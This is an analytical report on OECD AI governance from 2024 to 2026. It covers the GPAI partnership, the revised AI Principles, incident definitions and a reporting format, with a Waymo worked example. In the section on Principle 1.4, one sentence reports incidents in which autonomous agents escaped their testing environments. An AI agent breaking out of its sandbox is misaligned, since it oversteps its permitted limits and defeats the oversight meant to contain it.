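# The OECD Digital Policy Committee and AI governance, 2024 to 2025

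## The committee, its new name and the partnership with GPAI

The Digital Policy Committee (DPC) is the body in which governments prepare the digital-policy standards of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a 38-country intergovernmental organisation. It covers artificial intelligence (AI) alongside telecommunications networks, data protection, digital security and statistics. In 2024 and 2025 its AI work centred on four things: a partnership with another intergovernmental body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI); a revision of the OECD's 2019 AI Principles; common definitions and a reporting format for incidents in which AI systems cause harm; and a questionnaire for organisations that follow a code of conduct the G7 group of large economies issued in 2023. All of this work is voluntary and not legally binding, so its effect depends on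 which governments and companies join, what joining commits them to and what they do afterwards.

### How the OECD makes standards and papers

The OECD's governing body is the Council, where ambassadors from the member countries sit with the European Commission, according to the terms of reference for the OECD's AI expert network (OECD, 2024). Ministers sometimes take the ambassadors' place. National officials compare policies and agree on advice in committees below the Council, each covering a field such as trade, health or competition. A committee can give part of its field to a working party, a specialised group that reports to it. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, does most of the research and drafting.

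The main kind of standard in digital policy is the Recommendation. A committee proposes the text and the Council adopts it under Article 5(b) of the OECD's founding convention of 1960. A Recommendation is not binding, but the OECD expects the governments that accept it, called Adherents, to carry it out. Adherents need not be OECD members. The committee proposed the AI Principles, and ministers meeting as the Council adopted them on 22 May 2019 in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). By April 2024 the Recommendation had 46 Adherents.

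Most of the committee's output consists of reports and guidance that never become standards. The Secretariat drafts a paper, delegates comment, and the committee approves and "declassifies" it, which lifts the restriction on circulation and allows publication. Delegates can do this at a meeting or by written procedure, in which they receive the draft with a deadline for replies. A paper on which the DPC worked with the OECD's industry committee was approved and declassified on 20 November 2025, and the Secretariat then prepared it for publication. Some documents go up to the Council. When the committee on public governance finished a review of the Recommendation on digital government in March 2024, it sent the report to the Council to note and declassify. Approval of a paper shows that the delegates could agree on its text but does not oblige their governments to act on it.

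### The committee's names and record

The Council created the committee on 1 April 1982 as the Committee for Information, Computer and Communications Policy. It became the Committee on Digital Economy Policy (CDEP) in 2014, according to the OECD's *In-Depth Evaluation of the Committee on Digital Economy Policy* (2021). The expert network's terms of reference date the present name, the Digital Policy Committee, to 2024. *The OECD's Contribution to Policies to Optimise the Digital Transformation*, a strategy paper that the OECD (2024) put before the Council on 12 April 2024, already uses that name, so the change came in the first months of the year. Neither document gives the exact date, the Council decision or the reason for the change.

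The strategy paper suggests why "economy" had become too narrow. In it, the OECD describes digital policy as concerning both the information technology sector and every other sector that technology is changing. The problems listed include mental health, social polarisation and the reliability of public information. The OECD also describes governments setting up digital ministries or units attached to a prime minister's office. The new name fits this wider field, though the paper does not make that connection.

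The OECD's *Participation Plan* for the committee lists five working parties:

- Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO)
- Connectivity Services and Infrastructures
- Data Governance and Privacy
- Digital Economics, Measurement, and Analysis
- Digital Security

AIGO dates from March 2022. Its delegates are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. The OECD describes AIGO's first priority as helping governments put the AI Principles into practice. Four outside groups also attend and nominate experts. They represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community.

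The 2021 evaluation assessed the committee's work from 2009 to 2020. On a nine-point scale, the evaluators rated its relevance high, the quality of its products high to very high, and its effectiveness medium to high. They called its functioning "highly satisfactory", the second-best of five grades. On effectiveness, programme data showed only moderate direct impact on policy, while the qualitative evidence, including interviews with policymakers, was more favourable.

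Attendance was the weak point, as fewer officials came from national capitals to the committee and several of its working parties than in the three years before the period began. Diplomats based in Paris can attend instead, but ministries at home usually have to apply the advice. The first of the evaluation's five recommendations was that the committee find out why officials from capitals were staying away. Because the OECD was evaluating one of its own bodies, this finding probably deserves more weight than the high marks. The evaluators also found that several non-member countries with a strong presence in the digital economy were only moderately engaged.

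By 2024 that second gap had become a strategic concern. The OECD observed in the April paper that much of the world's output, population and trade lay outside its membership, and that keeping its lead in digital policy would require "considerable engagement beyond" that membership. GPAI's members already included India, Brazil and Singapore.

### How GPAI came to join the OECD's work

GPAI began as a Canadian and French proposal for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate science panel, according to the Brookings assessment *A new institution for governing AI* (2024). The United States stayed out at first, but joined in 2020, partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, and backed a secretariat at the OECD. GPAI started on 15 June 2020 with fourteen countries and the European Union, and had grown to 29 members by 2024.

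The OECD hosted the secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw the expert working groups that did the research. Brookings traces three problems to the early years. Other members felt that Canada and France were in control. Contributions were small, voluntary or in kind, which made finances uncertain and led to staff turnover. Experts had joined expecting to recommend policy, but governments wanted them to supply practical tools and leave policy to bodies such as the OECD.

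GPAI had to decide on its hosting arrangement because the memorandum behind it, between Canada, France and the OECD, was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed in 2023, and GPAI's members agreed to a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024. The concept note that GPAI (2024) later adopted as its plan for the merger records that the talks failed but gives no reason. A working group that began with 18 members then met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered GPAI's Executive Council two options: keep the existing structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day.

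Settling the details took until the last week of the extension. The Executive Council approved the plan on 4 June, subject to clarifications about the research centres. One member then asked for further wording on equal treatment and budget oversight. Final approval came on 26 June, and ministers had until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as consent. Ministers announced the partnership in New Delhi on 3 July. The OECD's stated reason was the growing number of AI governance initiatives worldwide, which could overlap or diverge.

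### Who decides, and who pays

The concept note gives the partnership three governing bodies and a pool of experts. Only the Plenary and the Council take decisions.

| Body | Who sits in it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plenary | All members; outside groups and research centres as observers | Meets at least twice a year; decides the work programme, budget and new members; approves and declassifies papers |
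| Steering Group | Interested members, the EU, outside groups, research centres, heads of expert groups | Meets about monthly; prepares proposals but decides nothing |
| GPAI Council | Ministers of all members; senior figures from the outside groups | Sets general direction, endorses the Plenary's decisions, and was meant to issue a declaration each year |
| Expert community | Specialists from government, business, universities and civil society | Advises and works on projects |

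The Secretariat writes an outline of each paper with the relevant experts, and the Steering Group and then the Plenary comment on it. The Secretariat then drafts the full text and returns it to the Plenary, which approves and declassifies it for publication with both the GPAI and OECD logos. The Plenary works by consensus, so any member government can hold up a paper, while companies, unions and experts can only argue against it.

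The expert community combines GPAI's group with the OECD's network and now has more than 500 people, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The research centres, which by then included one in Tokyo, kept their national funding and each gained a seat on the Steering Group. Experts can run projects outside the official programme. The partnership's budget does not fund these projects, members have three weeks to comment on them, and the results carry a separate label.

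OECD members fund the partnership through their ordinary contributions to the organisation's core budget. GPAI proposed an annual fee of EUR 20 000 for everyone else, compared with the EUR 54 000 that members had been paying towards the old secretariat, and the fee was the same in 2026. Six countries paying it would bring in EUR 120 000 a year. Brookings puts the minimum budget for a new international body at five to seven million dollars a year, so the fee is more a condition of entry than a source of finance.

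### India and the meaning of "equal footing"

The partnership opened with 44 countries and the European Union. Six of the countries were not OECD members: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

A country outside the OECD can take part in the Digital Policy Committee as an Associate, a Participant or an Invitee. Participants have a continuing invitation, while Invitees come to particular meetings or agenda items when the committee asks them. No country was an Associate when the OECD drew up its participation plan, whose latest listed revision dates from May 2023. In April 2013 the Council invited India to become a Participant, but India had not accepted by the time of the plan and was still an Invitee. China was also an Invitee, having not accepted a similar invitation made in 2006.

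India hosted the GPAI meeting where the partnership was announced, then co-chaired the GPAI Plenary for the rest of 2024 with the Slovak Republic, which chaired AIGO. In GPAI, India can withhold its agreement to a paper, a work programme or a new member, just as the United States or Germany can. Senegal, another Invitee, and Serbia, which did not appear in the committee's plan, gained nearly as much. Argentina, Brazil and Singapore gained less because they were already Participants.

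These rights apply only within the partnership. The Recommendation on AI remains an OECD instrument, which the OECD Council revises on the committee's proposal. India can help decide what a GPAI paper advises on applying the AI Principles, but it has no seat on the Council, which adopts their wording. The terms of entry have also tightened. The original members had to have accepted either the Recommendation or a verbatim copy of its principles in GPAI's own terms of reference. New members must adhere to the Recommendation itself, as revised in May 2024.

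GPAI's six non-OECD members have an equal say over the partnership's work but very little say over the OECD, which runs it. In the concept note, GPAI defined equal footing as the absence of any distinction between members "in any aspect of the operation of the integrated partnership". Under the same note, that operation is subject to the OECD's rules of procedure, financial regulations and data protection rules. The Plenary approves the partnership's budget on the understanding that it forms part of the overall OECD budget, which the six have no role in adopting. The Secretariat is made up of OECD staff, and in June 2024 arrangements to open its posts to nationals of all members were still under way.

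The choice of chairs is the best evidence that the equality matters in practice. India held one of the two chairs in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026, so a country from outside the OECD has helped lead the partnership every year.

The merger also raises the question of whether GPAI gave up its independence. In December 2023 its ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, GPAI (2024) recalled that promise in its New Delhi declaration and announced the merger. According to Brookings, Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. By that standard, they lost something. Brookings supports the merger, arguing that the old arrangement had left most members with little influence and that the OECD could offer them more, along with steady funding and a direct route into policy. Its account of the old GPAI's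 weaknesses is convincing, but it was written in September 2024, before the new Plenary had met, and does not address the outsiders' position on rules and budget.

### The partnership's record since Belgrade

The Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December. Their declaration (GPAI, 2024) confirmed "GPAI" as the official name "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". The ministers also supported Serbia's efforts "to drive consensus on its new model", which suggests that some of the design was still open five months after the launch. The topics they listed for future work were jobs, data governance, intellectual property, risk, environmental effects, agriculture, biotechnology and the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI.

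In New Delhi, the ministers had reaffirmed the OECD's Recommendation on AI and the Recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. In Belgrade, someone suggested mentioning the UNESCO text again. The members could not reach consensus, according to the meeting record from GPAI (2025), and the final declaration does not mention the text. One delegation also needed more time for its internal approval. The EU's member states completed their approval on 19 December, in a written procedure that the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024) lists under "non-binding instruments".

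GPAI's ministers met in Paris in early 2025, but the year's main meeting was planned for Bratislava. In May the Slovak government told its EU partners to expect a summit on 25 and 26 November with a ministerial GPAI Council and a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the EU's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025). A Bratislava AI Forum took place that week. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes three events there: a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. It mentions no GPAI Council. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists no text from Bratislava, and its latest entry is still the Belgrade declaration. The 2024 design included a yearly declaration, which had lapsed after one round.

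The GPAI Council next met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Korea and Singapore co-chaired the meeting, which issued a co-chairs' summary instead of a declaration. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, bringing the partnership to 46 countries and the EU. *More partnerships, more insights, better tools* (OECD, 2025) reports that Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority had already helped extend the OECD's AI incidents monitor to Arabic in 2024. Applicants must show "a proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", and existing members judge by consensus whether they do. In their summary (GPAI, 2026), the co-chairs welcome the two countries but do not explain how members applied that test to either.

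The partnership's output since 2024 has been mostly papers, data and online tools. A common format for reporting AI incidents was an early product. The projects that ministers reviewed in February 2026 included live data on computing capacity and investment, wider use of the G7 reporting questionnaire, studies of AI in agriculture, and a toolkit to help governments plan AI policy, which was online by November. The OECD paper *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published in September, draws on interviews with organisations that develop or use AI systems that act with some autonomy. In February, ministers credited the partnership with bringing technical developments to policymakers' attention. They named no law or policy in their summary that a member government changed as a result.

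## The May 2024 revision of the AI Principles

The AI Principles, which every new member of GPAI must now accept, make up the two main sections of the OECD's Recommendation on AI. The first section contains five principles for everyone involved with AI systems, on widely shared benefits, human rights and the rule of law, openness about how systems work, safety, and accountability. The second contains five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the digital ecosystem, policy and regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The OECD Council has revised the text twice, changing the definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023 and much of the rest on 3 May 2024.

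### The definition of an AI system

The Digital Policy Committee and AIGO approved the new definition in a joint session on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it about three weeks later. The OECD lists the reasons for most of the changes in its background note to the Recommendation.

| Wording | What it covers | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any system that runs on machines, whatever its size or method | None |
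| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer states, or that a system picks up from rules or data | The old text covered only objectives that humans had defined |
| "infers, from the input it receives" | Working out how to produce an output; people or machines may supply the input | New |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | The kinds of output | "Content" is new and brings in generative AI |
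| "physical or virtual environments" | What the outputs can influence | "Physical" replaced "real" |
| "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Systems differ in how independently they act and how far they go on changing in use | Adaptiveness is new |

The definition has no threshold of capability or risk, so it covers spam filters as well as the largest language models. Lawmakers who adopt it have to set their own thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses the OECD definition to determine what counts as AI, then sorts systems by risk, bans some uses and requires checks on high-risk systems before they go on the market. The EU was still negotiating the Act in late 2023, which probably explains why the OECD changed the definition six months before the rest of the text.

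The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the same definition in its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also adopted the OECD's simplified account of an AI system's lifecycle, from planning and design to retirement. The convention binds the states that become parties to it. Uruguay was the first Latin American country to sign, and the Council of Europe counted 16 signatories before it, including the United States, Japan and the EU.

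### How the five-year review led to the revision

In 2019 the Council told the committee to report within five years on how governments were carrying out the Recommendation. AIGO developed the report, and the OECD (2024) published it on 24 April, just over a week before ministers met to adopt the new text.

Most of its evidence came from a database of national AI policies that the OECD has kept since 2020. Twice a year the OECD invites an official contact in each jurisdiction to report new policies through a structured survey, which covers details such as budgets and target groups. In January 2024 the database held 1 020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from Adherents and the EU. Forty-one Adherents had a national AI strategy and three more were writing one. In 2017 only a few countries had one.

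The OECD also sent AIGO delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. Most governments that replied were positive about the Principles, but some found them too general to turn into practical measures, and several thought governments would also need to regulate. Respondents ranked cybersecurity threats and disinformation as the top risks of advanced AI, followed by bias and discrimination and risks to safety. The OECD attributes this ranking to "most Adherents", but only seven respondents answered the question. Seven replies are weak support for new wording on disinformation, although the G7 governments had expressed similar priorities in 2023. Seventeen respondents answered a matching question about opportunities and ranked productivity gains first.

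The OECD's verdict was the same for all ten provisions: the evidence indicated progress, and the provision remained relevant or was growing in importance. Only on jobs and skills did it add in its conclusion that governments needed to do more. It nevertheless proposed five main updates, and ministers adopted them all:

- address disinformation and protect the integrity of information
- cover misuse, and uses that the developer did not intend
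- clarify what transparency requires
- provide ways to deal with systems that cause harm or behave in undesired ways
- promote responsible business conduct, including co-operation with suppliers and users

### The 2019 and 2024 texts compared

The following table sets the 2019 clauses beside those in the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Provision | 2019 | 2024 |
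|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Growth and well-being | Protecting natural environments | Adds "environmental sustainability" |
| 1.2 Rights and values | Title: "Human-centred values and fairness" | Title names the rule of law, human rights, democratic values, fairness and privacy; text adds disinformation and misuse |
| 1.3 Transparency | Plain information to help people challenge an outcome | Plain information to help people understand an output; adds systems' capabilities and limitations |
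| 1.4 Safety | Safety, traceability and risk management | Safety and security, control of harmful systems, information integrity |
| 1.5 Accountability | One sentence on who is accountable | Adds traceability, risk management and responsible business conduct |
| 2.1 Research | Research funding and open datasets | Adds open science and open-source tools |
| 2.2 Ecosystem | Digital technologies and infrastructure | Names data, computing and connectivity; adds inclusiveness and sustainability |
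| 2.3 Policy | Support for deployment; controlled testing | Adds outcome-based approaches and interoperable governance |
| 2.4 Work | Training and help for displaced workers | Adds social protection and the quality of public services |
| 2.5 Co-operation | Comparable "metrics" | Comparable "indicators" |

Clause 1.2 applies to AI actors, meaning the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems. Respect for human rights and democratic values now includes "addressing misinformation and disinformation amplified by AI". The same sentence protects freedom of expression, and the ministers left each government to decide how to reconcile the two. The 2019 clause required safeguards such as "capacity for human determination". Under the 2024 clause, safeguards should also address intentional misuse, accidental misuse and uses outside the system's intended purpose. It is therefore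 no longer enough for a developer to say that it did not intend its product for a harmful use.

The most important addition for advanced AI, in Principle 1.4, is that mechanisms should exist to override a system, repair it or take it out of service safely if it risks "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD traced this proposal to the debate about humans losing control of AI systems, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, from December 2026, links renewed debate about AI risk to recent incidents in which autonomous agents escaped their testing environments.

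The ministers qualified this duty twice, with "as appropriate" and "as needed". They did not define undue harm or say who decides that behaviour is undesired. Clause 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for respecting the other principles "based on their roles", but does not divide the work between the developer of a model and a company that builds a product on it. In announcing the revision, the OECD (2024) referred to "robust mechanisms and safeguards", which is stronger than the wording of clause 1.4. A government could claim to be following clause 1.4 whether it required a tested shutdown procedure for every advanced model or left the matter to companies.

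The Recommendation leaves a similar loophole on information integrity, meaning people's access to accurate and varied sources, by calling for mechanisms to strengthen it "where technically feasible". A company could argue that no reliable method yet exists for labelling or tracing AI-generated content, and the Recommendation has no test for judging that argument. Some flexibility is reasonable in a text that covers both small firms and the largest developers. But the OECD set no minimum that applies to everyone, so two countries can implement the same clause in almost entirely different ways.

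In Principle 1.3, the new qualifier "where feasible and useful" may have weakened an older commitment. The 2019 clause called for giving people harmed by an AI system plain information about the factors and logic behind its result, so that they could challenge it. The 2024 clause calls for plain information to help people understand an output, and only where the qualifier is met. People who want to challenge an output should still receive information that enables them to do so, but it no longer has to be plain. *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) describes the change as a shift from understanding to challenging, which is the reverse of what the two legal texts show.

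*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI that cannot do what its makers promise, reports a complaint from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) that the update weakened the language on contesting decisions and on algorithmic bias. The complaint about contesting decisions is the stronger of the two. The complaint about bias concerns the word "harmful", which the ministers put before "bias" in 1.5 and 2.1. The OECD said the Principles should target bias that leads to unfairness, discrimination or stereotyping, rather than every statistical bias. That is a sensible technical distinction, but it also allows a company to dispute whether a bias is harmful before doing anything about it.

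The revision moved traceability and risk management from Principle 1.4, on safety, to Principle 1.5, on accountability. Traceability means keeping records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system so that others can analyse its outputs later. The OECD moved both duties because they apply to all five principles, not only to safety. The risks to manage now include risks to labour rights and intellectual property. Giardini and Fritz had matched 74 types of regulatory requirement in different countries to the Principles, and they repeated the exercise for the new text. The share under accountability rose by 8 percent, to 32 percent of the total, because of the revised text rather than any change in national laws.

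The revision added "interoperable" governance to clause 2.3. By this the OECD means national frameworks that differ but are compatible, so that a company can meet one country's rules without breaking another's. Under the clause, governments should co-operate towards this "as appropriate". The environmental addition to clause 1.1 is smaller still. The OECD had pointed to the energy and water that AI computing consumes, but the ministers added sustainability only as a general aim, with no duty to measure or report that consumption.

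### The argument over non-binding principles

The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* defends the voluntary approach, arguing that governments can adapt non-binding principles to their own conditions and at a manageable pace, while adoption still represents a strong commitment. However, governments that do not follow through face no penalty. The definition of an AI system is the strongest example in favor of this approach, because the OECD could revise it quickly and others could then write it into binding law.

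Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had used the Principles in their national AI strategies. The British and Israeli governments based their own cross-sector principles on the OECD's, and the US standards agency, NIST, drew on them for its AI Risk Management Framework.

The policy totals are much weaker evidence. The OECD's review lists a 2016 French law on government algorithms among its examples of transparency measures, and an Estonian language technology programme that began in 2018 under the recommendation on digital ecosystems. Both policies may be consistent with the Principles, but the Principles date from 2019 and cannot have caused them.

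The database's second weakness is that governments describe their own work. Aaronson (2023), in *Building Trust in AI*, examined its initiatives and found that governments had evaluated fewer than one percent of them. Governments had labelled 48 as evaluated, but only four had a finished evaluation with a clear method. Aaronson also found gaps between what governments told the OECD and what their own websites showed, including dead links and initiatives with no sign of any action. OECD staff replied that most of the initiatives dated from 2019 and 2020 and might be too recent to evaluate. That was a fair point about new programmes, but some on the list had been running for decades.

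The OECD may not be the source of later policies that resemble the Principles. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces many of the concepts in the Principles to earlier EU thinking. New Zealand, for example, explicitly drew on the European Commission's ethics guidelines for its AI principles. Governments may also arrive at similar rules because they face similar problems. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) makes this point about the public lists in which governments disclose their AI systems, and states that showing a policy spread from one place to another requires evidence of a link, such as a copied template or technical assistance.

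Agreement between countries is also uneven. According to *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), explainability and reliability became more common in national strategies after 2020, but countries continued to diverge on human values and inclusion. All of these appear in the Principles, so a common text has not been enough to align countries' priorities. There is evidence that the OECD has influenced how governments define AI and organise their policies, but much less is known about whether it has changed what they or companies do.

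The OECD has since built a better measuring tool, the AI Index. It meant the index to inform the 2024 review but did not publish the technical paper, *AI Index* (OECD, 2026), until 19 February 2026. The index combines data on national policies and institutions under five headings, one for each recommendation to governments. According to the paper, the index covers only OECD members so far and is not "an absolute measure of implementation". It can show where one country is weaker than another, but cannot isolate the effect of the Principles.

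### What has happened to the text since

The Recommendation had 47 Adherents on the day of the revision, including the EU. Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025, eight months before it entered GPAI, and the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) counts it among ten Adherents from outside the OECD. The OECD's overview page still lists 47, which appears to be out of date. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, yet it has accepted a principle whose title includes "democratic values". Its joining widens the Recommendation's reach but makes adherence a weaker sign of what a government will do.

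For companies, the main follow-up is the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* dates to 19 February 2026. The OECD wrote it to help enterprises apply both the AI Principles and its older standards on responsible business conduct, so it helps them put the new wording in 1.5 into practice. AusNCP, the Australian government's contact point for those standards, calls it the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available in its own *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. AusNCP also announced an online tool for comparing national frameworks, planned for mid-2026. Civil society groups had lobbied for a stronger text. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch regrets that the final version fails to identify many risks to people and the environment, but still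 considers it useful.

The United States has moved away from parts of the 2024 text. The OECD's review had cited President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the NIST framework as examples of progress. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. These changes conflict with the disinformation wording in Principle 1.2 and fit poorly with the new aim of environmental sustainability. They are harder to call a breach, because the administration presents its policy as a defence of free speech, which 1.2 also protects, and the Recommendation has no procedure for deciding whether an Adherent has balanced the two correctly.

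The committee will have to address such differences in its next report to the Council, due by 3 May 2029. After that, the Council requires a report only every ten years.

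## Defining and reporting AI incidents

The AI Principles call for safe systems, and for ways to override or repair those that misbehave. Governments can learn from failures only if they hear about them and describe them in comparable terms. In January 2023 the OECD formally set up an expert group on AI incidents to develop a common reporting format and an online database, the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM). *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) provides the definitions that both the format and the database needed, based on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. The Digital Policy Committee approved the paper by written procedure in March 2024, and the OECD published it in May. The definitions are not a Recommendation, so governments have made no commitment to use them.

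### The five definitions

The OECD separates events that have caused harm from those that only could, then grades both by severity.

| Term | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | A hazard that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or an AI disaster |
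| AI incident | An event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm |
| Serious AI incident | An incident that causes death or a serious form of one of the four harms |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources |

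The four kinds of harm are:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Under the definitions, disinformation and hate speech count as breaches of fundamental rights, while financial losses and damage to a company's reputation count as harm to property. Election interference counts as disruption of infrastructure in countries that class elections as critical, and as harm to communities elsewhere, so two governments could apply the definitions correctly and still classify the same event differently.

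An incident can happen before a system is released, for example if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on protected work. Misuse also counts, whether or not it is deliberate. Near misses are classed as hazards. For a hazard, the OECD requires only that harm be plausible and sets no minimum probability. It leaves each jurisdiction to decide what makes an event serious. The only firm test is that a disruption to infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious. A week-long power cut that engineers repaired might not meet this test, but any deaths it caused would still make it a serious incident.

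### How the OECD built the reporting format

The reporting format followed on 28 February 2025, after GPAI had approved it in December 2024. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) drew on four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, AIM, and the AI Incident Database, an independent collection checked by human reviewers. These yielded 88 candidate criteria, meaning pieces of information that a report might contain. The OECD kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. The overlap would be stronger evidence of international agreement if three of the four sources were not the OECD's own.

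The 29 criteria fall into eight groups, which the OECD calls dimensions.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Groups affected |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
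| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model, interaction between systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task, level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the event |

The OECD cut the technical criteria the most, keeping only four of the 25 on data and models. This makes the form easier for someone outside the company to complete, but the incident report will contain less about why the system failed.

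Only seven criteria are mandatory:

- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are optional. A report can therefore be complete without identifying the system, which would make it hard to spot a second failure of that system. Submitters, by contrast, are asked for their role, email address and affiliation, which could discourage employees who fear retaliation. Perset and colleagues allow organisations that build their own reporting forms to make more criteria mandatory. A national authority should at least require the date and the system's name.

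### A worked example: Waymo's cars in a construction closure

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports both events and Waymo's statement that the first involved no injuries or collisions.

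On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

A report on the Route 101 event might fill in the mandatory fields as follows. The classification is the author's own, not the OECD's.

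| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Driverless cars enter a freeway construction closure |
| Description | Three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101; Waymo reported no injuries or collisions |
| Link to the AI system | Direct cause; failure to act, because the cars did not respond correctly to the closure |
| Submitter | A researcher with no connection to Waymo, who gives a role, email address and affiliation |
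| Supporting material | The department's statement and news reports |
| Severity | Serious hazard |
| Type of harm | Physical (potential) |

The event is a hazard because the cars could have hit someone but did not. It is a serious hazard because a car driving into a work zone could plausibly kill a road worker.

The argument for calling it an incident is that it disrupted infrastructure. The reporting format lists transport among critical functions, and the definition of an incident sets no minimum length or severity for a disruption. However, crews had already closed that stretch of road, and Potter mentions no blocked traffic or interrupted roadworks. If the workers had to stop even for a few minutes, a strict reader could call the event an incident. The state's ban should not count as the disruption, because it was a response to the danger. If it did count, any regulator that acted before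 someone was hurt would turn a hazard into an incident.

If the three cars had stopped in the open lanes beside the closure and caused a traffic jam, the event would have been an incident even without injuries, because the cars would have disrupted a freeway. It would not have been a serious incident, because a traffic jam is temporary.

In a real case from April 2024, six Waymo cars entered a closed road near a Highway 101 ramp in San Francisco and caused a traffic jam. AIM's entry on the event, the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Traffic Chaos by Entering Closed Road in San Francisco* (2024), follows the same reasoning and classes it as an incident because it disrupted critical infrastructure.

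AIM's treatment of construction zones is less consistent. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4 000 robotaxis because they had repeatedly failed to avoid closed freeway work zones. AIM classed the event as an incident on the grounds that "harm or risk of harm" had occurred or was imminent (OECD, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S*, 2026). But the OECD defines a risk of harm without any actual harm as a hazard.

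### How AIM finds and counts incidents

These inconsistencies matter because AIM, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, relies on software to classify events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process it has used since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150 000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM retrieves the groups tagged with AI concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
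2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then classes the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and adds details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
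5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The third step makes the classification depend partly on how journalists frame a story. If two of three articles discuss what might have happened and only one describes the injury, AIM can record an actual incident as a hazard.

AIM held about 19 533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, according to the OECD's *AIM* front page. How quickly it adds entries is less clear, because the methodology page gives both about 10 a day and an average of 30 a day.

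The total number of incidents reported in the media does not measure how many harmful events occur. The OECD acknowledges in its *AI Incidents* overview that the media probably cover only a small subset of them. The total omits faults that companies fix quietly and cases where someone loses a benefit because of an automated decision but never contacts a journalist.

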